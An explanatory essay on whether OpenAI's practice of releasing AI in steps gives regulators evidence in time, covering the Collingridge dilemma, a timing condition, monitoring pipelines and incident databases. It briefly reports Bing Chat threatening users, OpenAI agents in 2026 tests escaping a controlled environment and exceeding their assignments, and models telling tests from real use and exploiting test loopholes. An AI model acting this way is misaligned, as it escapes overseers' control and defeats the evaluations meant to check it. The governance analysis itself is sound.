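# Does releasing AI in steps give regulators evidence in time?

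## The information problem and the practice of releasing AI in steps

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI systems and using the lessons from each release to prepare for the next. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle, arguing that developers learn more about a system's risks from real use than from research alone, and that releasing in steps gives society time to adjust. Governments want to learn how AI affects people and economies while rules can still change the outcome without excessive expense or disruption. Whether iterative deployment helps them depends on what evidence a release produces, who gets to see it and how soon.

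### The Collingridge dilemma

Before modern AI, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as a dilemma of information and control. While a technology is young, a government could steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, so much has grown up around the technology that "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

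The two halves have a common source. A young technology keeps changing its form, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that its effects become evident only once people have built it into products, scaled it up and worked it into economic life. Those same steps entrench the technology, so a society tends to become dependent on it in the course of learning its effects.

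Collingridge took one of his examples from electricity supply. Planners worried mainly about failing to meet demand, so they made high forecasts and built large central power stations. With plentiful supply, consumers used more electricity, and demand rose towards the forecast. This made the forecast look sound, so the planners ordered more large stations. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Investment in energy efficiency or in smaller, scattered plants always looked riskier. The example complicates the short version of the dilemma, because years of operating experience did not expose the mistake. The power stations had helped to create the demand that planners then took as evidence for building them.

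Lead, another of his cases, was different because experts raised the alarm early. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that many experts warned of likely damage to health at a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in the United States in 1925, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on environmental lead, and his findings became the basis for an erroneous limit on safe exposure. An early warning is of little use to a government that cannot check it independently.

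Collingridge saw ways to deal with the dilemma, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out in reply to those who cite only his pessimistic statement of it. He advised governments to keep their options open and to prefer decisions they could reverse. He measured reversibility by what he called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and he distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises the worry that, with AI, a government may turn to the reversible option too late.

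*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) contrasts two responses to the information problem. In anticipation, experts try to foresee consequences and design around them. In gradual introduction, a society adopts a technology in limited steps, monitors what happens and uses the findings to improve both the technology and the way it spreads. Van de Poel traces the gradual approach to the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal social reform over revolution, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that governments mostly have to muddle through by trial and error. A known weakness of anticipation is that it can fix attention on thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny robots that replicate until they have consumed the planet. Gradual introduction has requirements that are easy to skip. Van de Poel regards any new technology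 as a social experiment, whether or not anyone plans it as one, and argues that a responsible experiment must meet conditions that ensure learning and ethical conditions that protect the people exposed.

### Iterative deployment, from GPT-2 to a general principle

Iterative deployment is a gradual approach to releasing AI that OpenAI arrived at through its own products. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it, but withheld the full version. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model that November. This was a staged release, in which the developer starts with limited access and widens it step by step.

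OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and let selected developers and researchers send text to it and receive replies through an online interface (an API). OpenAI could therefore monitor how customers used GPT-3 and cut off their access, which it could not have done with a published model. It began with a private beta, reviewed what each customer proposed to build, and capped how much and how fast customers could use the model. It dropped the waiting list once it had more confidence in its ability to detect and stop misuse.

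OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported the results of nearly two years of this practice. The company had most feared influence operations, meaning organised campaigns of political disinformation. It found and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's replies, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study with longer replies then suggested that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. Both findings support the case for learning from use, since the company's own risk assessment had emphasised other risks. However, they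 come from a company's account of its own service, which gives no figures beyond "hundreds".

By 2025, OpenAI had set out a rationale for the practice in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes two views of how very capable AI will arrive. On the discontinuous view, it arrives in a sudden jump, so developers should prepare by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now attributes its decision to hold back GPT-2 to this view. On the continuous view, which the company has come to hold, AI develops through a long series of steadily more useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". The statement gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits into people's hands.

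The first famous staged release and the later principle rest on different reasoning. In 2019 OpenAI held a model back because of what people might do with it, while the later principle treats release itself as a source of safety. The 2025 statement does make exceptions. Where risks become unacceptable, the company expects to test in controlled settings, restrict a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The statement also calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. None of the three purposes refers to regulators, though elsewhere in the statement OpenAI mentions its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI. The arguments for and against the whole position depend on several separate premises.

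### What a regulator needs to know

A regulator and a developer that learns from use ask the same five questions, but the developer needs much less evidence to answer them. The developer only wants to repair a product, while the regulator has to decide whether to impose rules on a whole industry and may have to defend that decision before a court or a parliament.

| Question | Enough for a developer to fix its product | What a regulator needs |
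|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist? | One convincing case in its own records | Cases that outsiders can check, preferably from several companies |
| How often does it occur? | Whether cases are rising or falling on its own service | Cases as a share of all uses or all people exposed, across the market |
| How severe is it? | Whether the conduct breaks company policy | Injury or loss, including to people who never used the product |
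| What causes it? | Which feature, request or account produced it | Whether the harm would have happened without AI, and who is best placed to prevent it |
| Does a remedy work? | Fewer violations after a change | Less harm overall, at a cost the benefit justifies |

To act against the spam for dubious medical products, OpenAI needed only to recognise the pattern, close the accounts and adjust its detection. A health regulator would want to know how many people received the messages, how many bought the product and how many came to harm. It would also ask whether the spammers would have sent much the same messages without GPT-3, and whether they moved to another company's model after losing their accounts. OpenAI could not answer most of these questions from its own records, because the information is held by recipients, doctors and rival services.

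A count of "hundreds" of misusers does not show how common misuse is, known as its base rate, without the total number of users. A count of the people a company caught also does not show how many it missed.

In 2022, OpenAI wrote that the social impact of outputs at the scale of its service was even harder to measure than the outputs themselves, and that its internal studies had often "raised more questions than answers". It had seen large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, with some jobs lost and others created, but acknowledged that it lacked a good understanding of the net effect on employment. Four years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the science, drawing on more than 100 experts and guidance from nominees of over 30 countries. It found that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate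 images was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are was still limited. Public evidence was therefore enough to answer the first question in the table, but not the second or third.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. In the same survey, Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime.

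This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that technologies become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues add that early rules can become entrenched too, so that a poor measure may stay in force after everyone has seen that it fails. This gives a government a better reason to hesitate than ignorance alone, but it does not establish how long the government should wait. The survey deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

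Better testing before release may not resolve the dilemma. The survey describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. These findings support iterative deployment, at least as a source of information, because some facts will first emerge in real use. They also mean that the public will sometimes encounter a hazard before any regulator knows about it.

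### The timing condition

Good evidence that arrives too late has the same practical value as no evidence, at least for the harm in question. It is possible to state exactly what "in time" requires. Let the clock start when people are first exposed to a system, which is usually at release, and define six lengths of time:

- *D*, the time to detect: until someone notices a first sign of the hazard, including any lag between exposure and visible harm.
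- *V*, the further time to verify: until the evidence answers the regulator's five questions well enough to act on.
- *P*, the further time to decide on a policy.
- *E*, the further time to enforce it: until companies have actually changed what they do.
- *H*, the time from first exposure until the harm is done.
- *L*, the time from first exposure until the technology is locked in, or entrenched.

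Release informs regulators in time only if

*D* + *V* + *P* + *E* < min(*H*, *L*),

that is, only if the four stages together take less time than whichever comes first, the harm or the entrenchment. Collingridge had the core of this idea. He called a technology insensitive to error when the time needed to discover and remedy a mistake is short and the mistake costs little compared with the right choice, and he advised societies to prefer such technologies.

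The left side adds up four stages as if each had to finish before the next began, but a government can overlap them, for instance by drafting a rule while scientists are still checking the evidence. The quantities on the right are not always single dates. *H* is a real deadline when a harm arrives all at once, but other harms accumulate, and each year of delay reduces how much a rule could prevent. Entrenchment is also gradual. ChatGPT reached a hundred million users in less than two months, according to Just Security, but users who can easily switch to another product are not yet locked in, while a hospital or bank that has rebuilt its procedures around one may be. Models with open weights, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are an extreme case because nobody can recall them after release. For control of such a model, *L* is close to zero, even if rules can still reach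 its successors.

Written this way, the evidence dilemma becomes largely a choice about *V*. A regulator that accepts weaker proof shortens the left side but runs a greater risk of error. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that this can be the right choice where harms spread quickly through connected systems. It compares the choice to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least, and may achieve little by the time they know more. The analogy fits harms that multiply, but it is weaker for harms that grow slowly and at a steady rate, where waiting a year for better data adds only roughly a year's worth of damage.

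Iterative deployment can help on both sides of the inequality. Early use by real people may shorten *D*, and starting with a small group slows the technology's spread, which lengthens *H* and *L*. Iterative deployment does not directly affect *P* or *E*, which depend on legislatures, agencies and courts. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes what legal scholars call the "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

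Suppose detection takes six months, verification another six, the decision a year and enforcement another year, while the developer releases a stronger model every six months. The rule takes effect three years after the first release, when the sixth successor comes out. The developer can change its own filters in weeks and may have learned from each of those releases. The regulator's evidence is about the first model, so the rule is useful only to the extent that this evidence also applies to the sixth successor.

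## The argument that release supplies the evidence, premise by premise

Evidence about one model helps with a much later one only if the two share the same hazards. OpenAI's main argument for iterative deployment is that they largely will, because progress is continuous. If AI abilities grow in small steps, each system adds only a little to the hazards of the one before it. Users then meet a new hazard in a mild form, and the company can fix the fault before the next system arrives. After a sudden jump in ability, nobody would have had a milder version to practise on. OpenAI concludes that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says that people who expected a jump thought the launch of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

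### The case for learning through use

In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, writes that people considered the economic and social effects of railways, electricity and the internet only long after they had adopted them. Collingridge had much the same complaint. Lehane wants societies to make their choices about AI now, and to treat access to it as a right so that everyone can take part. A regulator could accept his account of the past and still doubt the remedy, because wide access also entrenches the technology faster.

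Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the bargain more bluntly in an interview with Politico on 4 October 2026. "The world should accept some bad things happening", he said, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, also quotes him as expecting people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *סם אלטמן*, reports that the bad things he listed were fraud, misuse and computer break-ins, and that he called it an unacceptable trade-off to leave the strongest AI with a few companies that decide who may use it. Common Dreams, in *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), reports that he also made a claim about learning, linking lighter regulation to accepting some harm "as society figures out the resilience".

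Altman made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks", especially a serious loss of human control over AI. Tom's Guide took him to mean that he does not believe in such risks. Digital Trends, in *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*, took him to mean that they are unacceptable, and added that he had agreed with a recent call to slow the most advanced systems. That agreement makes the second reading more likely.

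Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a version of the case that is independent of AI companies' interests in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. New methods, such as large language models, come first. Companies then have to turn the methods into products, and people and organisations have to decide to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They present this gradual course as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, and to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures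 designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

Resilience needs less specific evidence than prevention does. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can cope with a computer attack whether or not the attacker used AI, so nobody first has to establish how much AI contributed. But resilience offers little protection against a harm from which a society cannot recover. Slow adoption gives governments more time by postponing entrenchment, but it also postpones evidence of harms that appear only after many people have adopted the technology.

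### Who learns from a release

Developers, the public and regulators can learn different things from a release. Developers find out which requests and features cause trouble, and change the model or its safeguards. The public finds out what AI can do and adjusts its habits, such as by ringing a relative back before sending money to a voice that sounds like theirs. Regulators learn whether an industry needs new rules. Defenders of iterative deployment usually appeal to what developers and the public learn, which helps a regulator only if somebody passes the information on.

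Evidence from a release does not always reach regulators. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, in February 2023, users found that it sometimes took on aggressive personalities and even threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that Microsoft patched the problem and moved on without ever publishing a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it. Microsoft learned enough to repair the product, and users learned that a chatbot can become hostile, but regulators, rival developers and independent researchers did not learn why it had happened. A quick repair can even destroy evidence, because nobody outside the company can study the fault once it is fixed.

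### The five premises

Five premises must be true for release to inform regulators in time. No defender of iterative deployment sets out all five, but OpenAI's statement touches on several. The company expects real use to reveal threats, hopes that policymakers will learn from the experience it shares, and wants to start countering a harm when its first signs appear.

| Premise | What must hold | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
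|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A system's risks show in its use | Later investigations find few serious hazards that use had missed | Serious hazards come to light only in laboratories, in unreleased models or among people who never used the product |
| Disclosure | Those who see the risks tell the state | Auditors compare company records with regulators' files and find the same incidents in both | Lawsuits or leaks reveal incidents that a company knew about and kept to itself |
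| Carry-over | Lessons from one system hold for the next | Risk forecasts based on the old model prove accurate for the new one | New kinds of harm appear, or old safeguards fail, soon after a new release |
| Early signs | Small early effects foretell large later ones | Most large harms had smaller forerunners that observers could tell from false alarms | Large harms arrive without forerunners, or false alarms swamp the real ones |
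| Timely action | Governments act before entrenchment | Rules take effect while users can still switch at modest cost | Governments weaken or delay rules because too much already depends on the technology |

Visibility and disclosure largely determine how long it takes to detect and verify a hazard. Carry-over and early signs determine whether the evidence is still relevant when a government uses it. The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one make the whole argument much more doubtful. If each premise held for 80% of hazards, independently of the others, all five would hold for 0.8⁵ of them, or about one in three. In practice the premises are not independent, and some hazards satisfy all of them easily. Spam, for example, is visible, familiar and similar from one model to the next, so a regulator can learn a good deal about it from release.

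### Visibility and disclosure

Some effects are much easier to notice in use than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a group of people and can check fairly easily that it has stopped. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained this way still describe different groups with subtly different words and associations. This bias is rarely visible in a single reply, so a regulator who relied on complaints might conclude that the problem had gone.

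Other hazards come to light before release. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing AI Futures* that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, exceeded their assignments and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators did not anticipate. The incident supports part of the case for iterative deployment, because OpenAI learned something from running the systems that it had not worked out in advance. But no customer was involved, and a regulator who watched only released products would have had to wait for OpenAI to report the incident.

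OpenAI did disclose that incident, and it has committed more generally to "work in public" so that policymakers can learn from its experience. Casper and colleagues reply that voluntary disclosures tend to make a company look good, while candour can hurt it in court. American lawyers advise firms to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers may later obtain the documents, and in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) Ford's internal communications about risk counted against it. A company may therefore fail to disclose a hazard because nobody wrote it down. A regulator cannot tell from one published incident, however frank the account, how many others exist, and only outside access to the company's records could settle that.

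### Carry-over and early signs

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, challenged the continuity argument in an interview with the journalist Beatrice Nolan for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ greatly from the old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this by saying that earlier insights are not definitive for future systems.

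Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI online as "thezvi", goes further in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He expects phase changes, points at which earlier precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, and thinks several OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to its later reasoning systems, may already have brought them. He also objects to waiting for observed effects, because if AI's abilities grow exponentially, a government that responds only to harm it can already see will always respond too late.

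Steady progress can produce a sudden hazard. Suppose a criminal task takes 50 steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 8% of attempts, and at 99% about 61%. This calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model cannot correct its mistakes, so real tasks will not follow it exactly. Still, regulators who counted only completed crimes would have had little warning at the first stage, when measuring reliability at each step would have shown them steady improvement throughout. Lessons may carry over from one model to the next if regulators have the right measurements, even where the record of past harm is misleading.

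Mowshowitz agrees that release with proper precautions helps at present, and he defends OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 on the same grounds. The full model turned out to do little harm, but nobody knew that beforehand, and releasing it in steps let OpenAI find out while it could still withdraw the model. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He would let a company move faster when it keeps the model on its own computers, because it then has more options if something goes wrong.

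A clean record can be misleading evidence. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in disaster in 1986, and that the successes encouraged people to neglect safety warnings. The premise held in that case, since there were early signs, but people didn't heed them. The Center for AI Policy, in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), adds that people can sometimes foresee a disaster that has no recent precedent. Geologists came to expect an eruption of Mount St. Helens with some confidence, although it had been quiet for more than a century. They had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes, but they could study the mountain's older deposits and measure its tremors. AI researchers agree less about what would count as a warning sign, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor, in an earlier book,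 dismissed attempts to put a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI.

Altman's position depends on this premise, and the interview does not settle whether it holds. If fraud and hacking are early, mild forms of the dangers he calls catastrophic, tolerating them gives society some practice, and a rise in them is a reason to tighten the rules. But if loss of control is a different kind of danger, regulators will learn almost nothing about it from years of watching fraud, and the evidence will have to come from tests.

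### Consent and the burden of proof

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects to gradual release itself in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill. He imagines a drug company announcing that the best way to handle its drug's known safety problems is to sell it gradually and let people get used to it. Nobody would accept this, he writes, because drug companies must first show that a product is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who gave informed consent. He wants the same burden of proof for AI and calls gradual release "utterly empty as a safety measure".

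That last claim is too strong, since OpenAI did find and stop misusers of GPT-3 and revised its ideas about what misusers wanted. The comparison with medicine also has limits. A drug trial tests a defined dose for a defined condition, while people use a general AI model for almost anything. The victims of an AI-written scam would not be among the volunteers in a trial, and presumably the scammers would not be either. Mizrahi also notes that drug companies go on studying long-term effects after approval, so even in medicine, trials do not find everything.

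His argument is stronger on who has to act first. A drug regulator receives the trial results before the product goes on sale, so disclosure does not depend on the company's goodwill. If the regulator takes a year to decide, the public waits a year for the drug. With iterative deployment, the public uses the system during that year. Much of the time for verification and decision (*V* and *P* in the timing condition) therefore falls before exposure in medicine and after it in AI. Delays in drug approval also harm patients, sometimes seriously, so the comparison does not show that approval before sale would be better for every AI product. But it does show that "learning from use" leaves open who is harmed when learning is slow.

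Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 statement, which attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a belief in sudden jumps. According to Brundage, none of the caution rested on that belief, and the stepwise release, with lessons shared along the way, already foreshadowed iterative deployment. He feared that the new account would create a burden of proof under which concerns look alarmist and people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding a model back. In the same statement, however, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It leaves the criteria for release to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. If Brundage is right about 2019, a belief in continuous progress is compatible with a good deal of caution, and does not by itself show who should bear the burden of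 proof.

David Robinson, who helped to draft that framework, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Gulf News's *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. Periodic failures are tolerable, even useful, while each one does little harm and can be reversed. Robinson argues that failures become more harmful as models become more capable and autonomous, which would weaken the case for trial and error even if everyone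 learned from each mistake.

### Timely action and the bar for evidence

Defenders of learning through use disagree about how much time governments have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. The OpenAI Foundation, in *Resilience in the Age of AI*, says that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to electricity, but will have only years with AI, so they must build the protections alongside the technology. If the foundation's estimate is right, a government that waits for a full record of harm will probably act too late.

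Casper and colleagues explain how a government can get stuck in that position. Suppose it refuses to regulate until it has strong evidence. Developers hold much of the evidence and have no duty to collect it or hand it over, so the evidence stays weak and the government keeps waiting. They recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had undeclared ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties would be a reason to check the appeal's argument carefully, but they would not refute it.

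To escape the circle, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, such as duties to register models or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing information.

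Casper and colleagues answer two objections from developers. To the complaint that paperwork is a burden, they reply that it is much lighter than a ban and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work. To the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from facts about what it consumes. They are less convincing when they call the burden of registering a system by mistake practically negligible. That may be true of filling in a form, but reports help only if a government employs people who can read and check them.

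The appeal they criticise demands a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". It also calls for registration, monitoring and incident reporting, but gives regulators no definite role. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the law should compel developers to provide information that both camps want. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union required developers to report periodically on how people used their released models and what effects this had.

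## How the use of a released system becomes evidence for a regulator

A company that runs a chatbot can record what people type and how the system replies. A regulator also needs to know what happened next, and the only record of that may be in a hospital, a police station or somebody's memory. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that accumulates after release into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which companies have built a model into their products, and how heavily each industry or region uses it. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product. Impact and incident information covers the effects on society, including accidents and near misses.

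Stein and colleagues want governments to connect the three. For example, if a regulator knew that many employers screened job applications with the same few AI systems, it could check whether the same kinds of applicant were doing worse at all of them. No single employer could see this in its own records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and finds that every kind of information is scarce.

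| Information | Example | Who usually has it | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Volume of requests from banks or hospitals | The company hosting the model | Limited; researchers often piece it together from surveys and voluntary reports |
| Application usage | Share of requests that concern medical advice | The company behind the application | Inconsistent practices, few standards, unresolved privacy concerns |
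| Impacts and incidents | Injuries, lost jobs, unfair refusals | The people affected, and those who treat, employ or report on them | Voluntary databases that do not fit together |

Who has the information also depends on how the model reaches the user. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it has the whole record of use. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, relies on an OpenAI model. Duolingo knows the learners, while OpenAI processes their messages and has to respect Duolingo's confidentiality. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record. Organisations that use AI can lack information too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, consulted about 200 outside experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of them could not see what other firms' applications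 did with their data, or which AI services their own staff used on personal accounts.

### From a request to an alarm

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a program that breaks into payroll accounts and says a company hired him to test its security. Nothing in his request proves this or shows what he will do with the program, and honest security testers ask for similar things. A careful criminal could also split the work into parts that look harmless, or take half of it to another company's model, so that neither company sees the whole plan.

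The company then stores the exchange in a log, which records the words but often little of the context. If the man used another firm's application, the company hosting the system may not know who he is. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that investigators would also want to know what an AI agent did, what permissions it had and how the company had recently changed its safeguards. Existing memory systems for agents may not keep enough information to trace an incident. Fuller logs would help but would also put privacy at risk, because people type private matters into chatbots and attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even from anonymised data.

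Next, automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers. Fast filters check requests and replies as they happen, slower and more thorough classifiers examine what those filters flag, and other programs periodically search the logs for patterns. These layers can miss problems their designers did not anticipate. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Misuse may be even harder to catch automatically, because misusers try to look like ordinary customers.

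Rare misuse is also hard to find, because even a very good classifier will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 billion conversations include 100 real attempts at serious harm, and that the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the harmless conversations. It raises 80 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,250 is real. Reading the alarms at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours. If the billion conversations took place in a single week, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers.

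Further layers of review can reduce the number of flagged cases. For example, a slower classifier and then human reviewers might each keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Real attempts left | Harmless conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | almost 1 billion |
| After the fast classifier | 80 | about 100,000 |
| After the slower classifier | 72 | about 1,000 |
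| After human review | about 65 | about 10 |

The company ends up with about 75 cases, most of them real, and never learns of the other 35 attempts. This result optimistically assumes that each layer makes its mistakes independently. In practice, all three layers may wrongly flag a novelist researching a thriller or miss a criminal with a good cover story.

The company could not have learned the 80% figure from use either. The fast classifier missed 20 attempts in a billion conversations, so reviewers sampling unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 50 million to find one. The company has to plant test cases instead, count how many the classifier catches, and assume that real misusers write like the testers. A regulator cannot interpret a count of detected cases without knowing how the company tested its detection.

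### From an alarm to an official's desk

A reviewer who opens the payroll conversation has the same text as the classifier and must guess whether the man is a tester or a thief. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they supervise. Some experts at the NIST workshops were also unsure what people should do after detecting an anomaly.

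If the reviewer decides that the man is a thief, the company may close his account. This protects the payroll office, at least for a while, but the company can no longer see what he does and will not learn whether the program would have worked. It could learn more by letting him continue under observation, at the risk of helping him commit the crime.

Staff then record the case, probably as a breach of one of the company's policies. The number of breaches they count each month depends on the policy and on how hard they look. A company that doubles its number of reviewers may record a sharp rise in misuse even if its users behave as they did before. The file leaves out most of what a regulator would ask about the payroll office, such as whether anyone lost money.

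The company may describe the case in a threat report, a published account of misuse it has stopped, or it may have to notify an authority confidentially. The law requires notification only in serious cases. Under the European Union's AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company has two days to report the disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report the rest. California requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition includes a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Neither law would require the company to report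 a payroll break-in that it stopped in time.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that European incident reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. California does not require publication either. They found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty in force as of May 2026, though New York's begins in 2027.

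An official then has to assess the report, and much depends on what the form asks. The European Commission's draft form asks what went wrong and what the likely cause was, and leaves the root cause to a later report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a form that asks from the start whether AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and whether misuse, human error or overreliance played a part. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions may produce vague answers unless an investigation follows, and that nobody may yet know the answers to detailed ones. An official who has only the company's summary cannot check the conversation for details that the reviewer thought unimportant.

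### What incident databases record

Officials can also look for evidence outside the companies. The main public sources are two databases built largely from news reports. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, whose editors check them and group those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards that could have led to an incident.

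The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 more between May and July 2026. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures danger, because the number of recorded incidents can rise when more people use AI or more reporters write about it, and their share of the news can fall when companies announce more products.

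Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a harm enters a database. Somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must meet the database's definition of an incident. Small differences at each step add up to a large bias. If a dramatic chatbot failure in the United States has a 90% chance of passing each step, it has a 53% chance of entering the database. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poor country might have a 50% chance at each step, which gives it less than a 2% chance overall. A regulator who set priorities by counting entries would mostly be prioritising harms that get news coverage. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents "themselves are so dependent on news coverage".

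The volunteer database also depends on a small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. The OECD's monitor has broader coverage but treats articles published more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so a single lawsuit can appear several times.

### Anecdotes, counts, rates and causes

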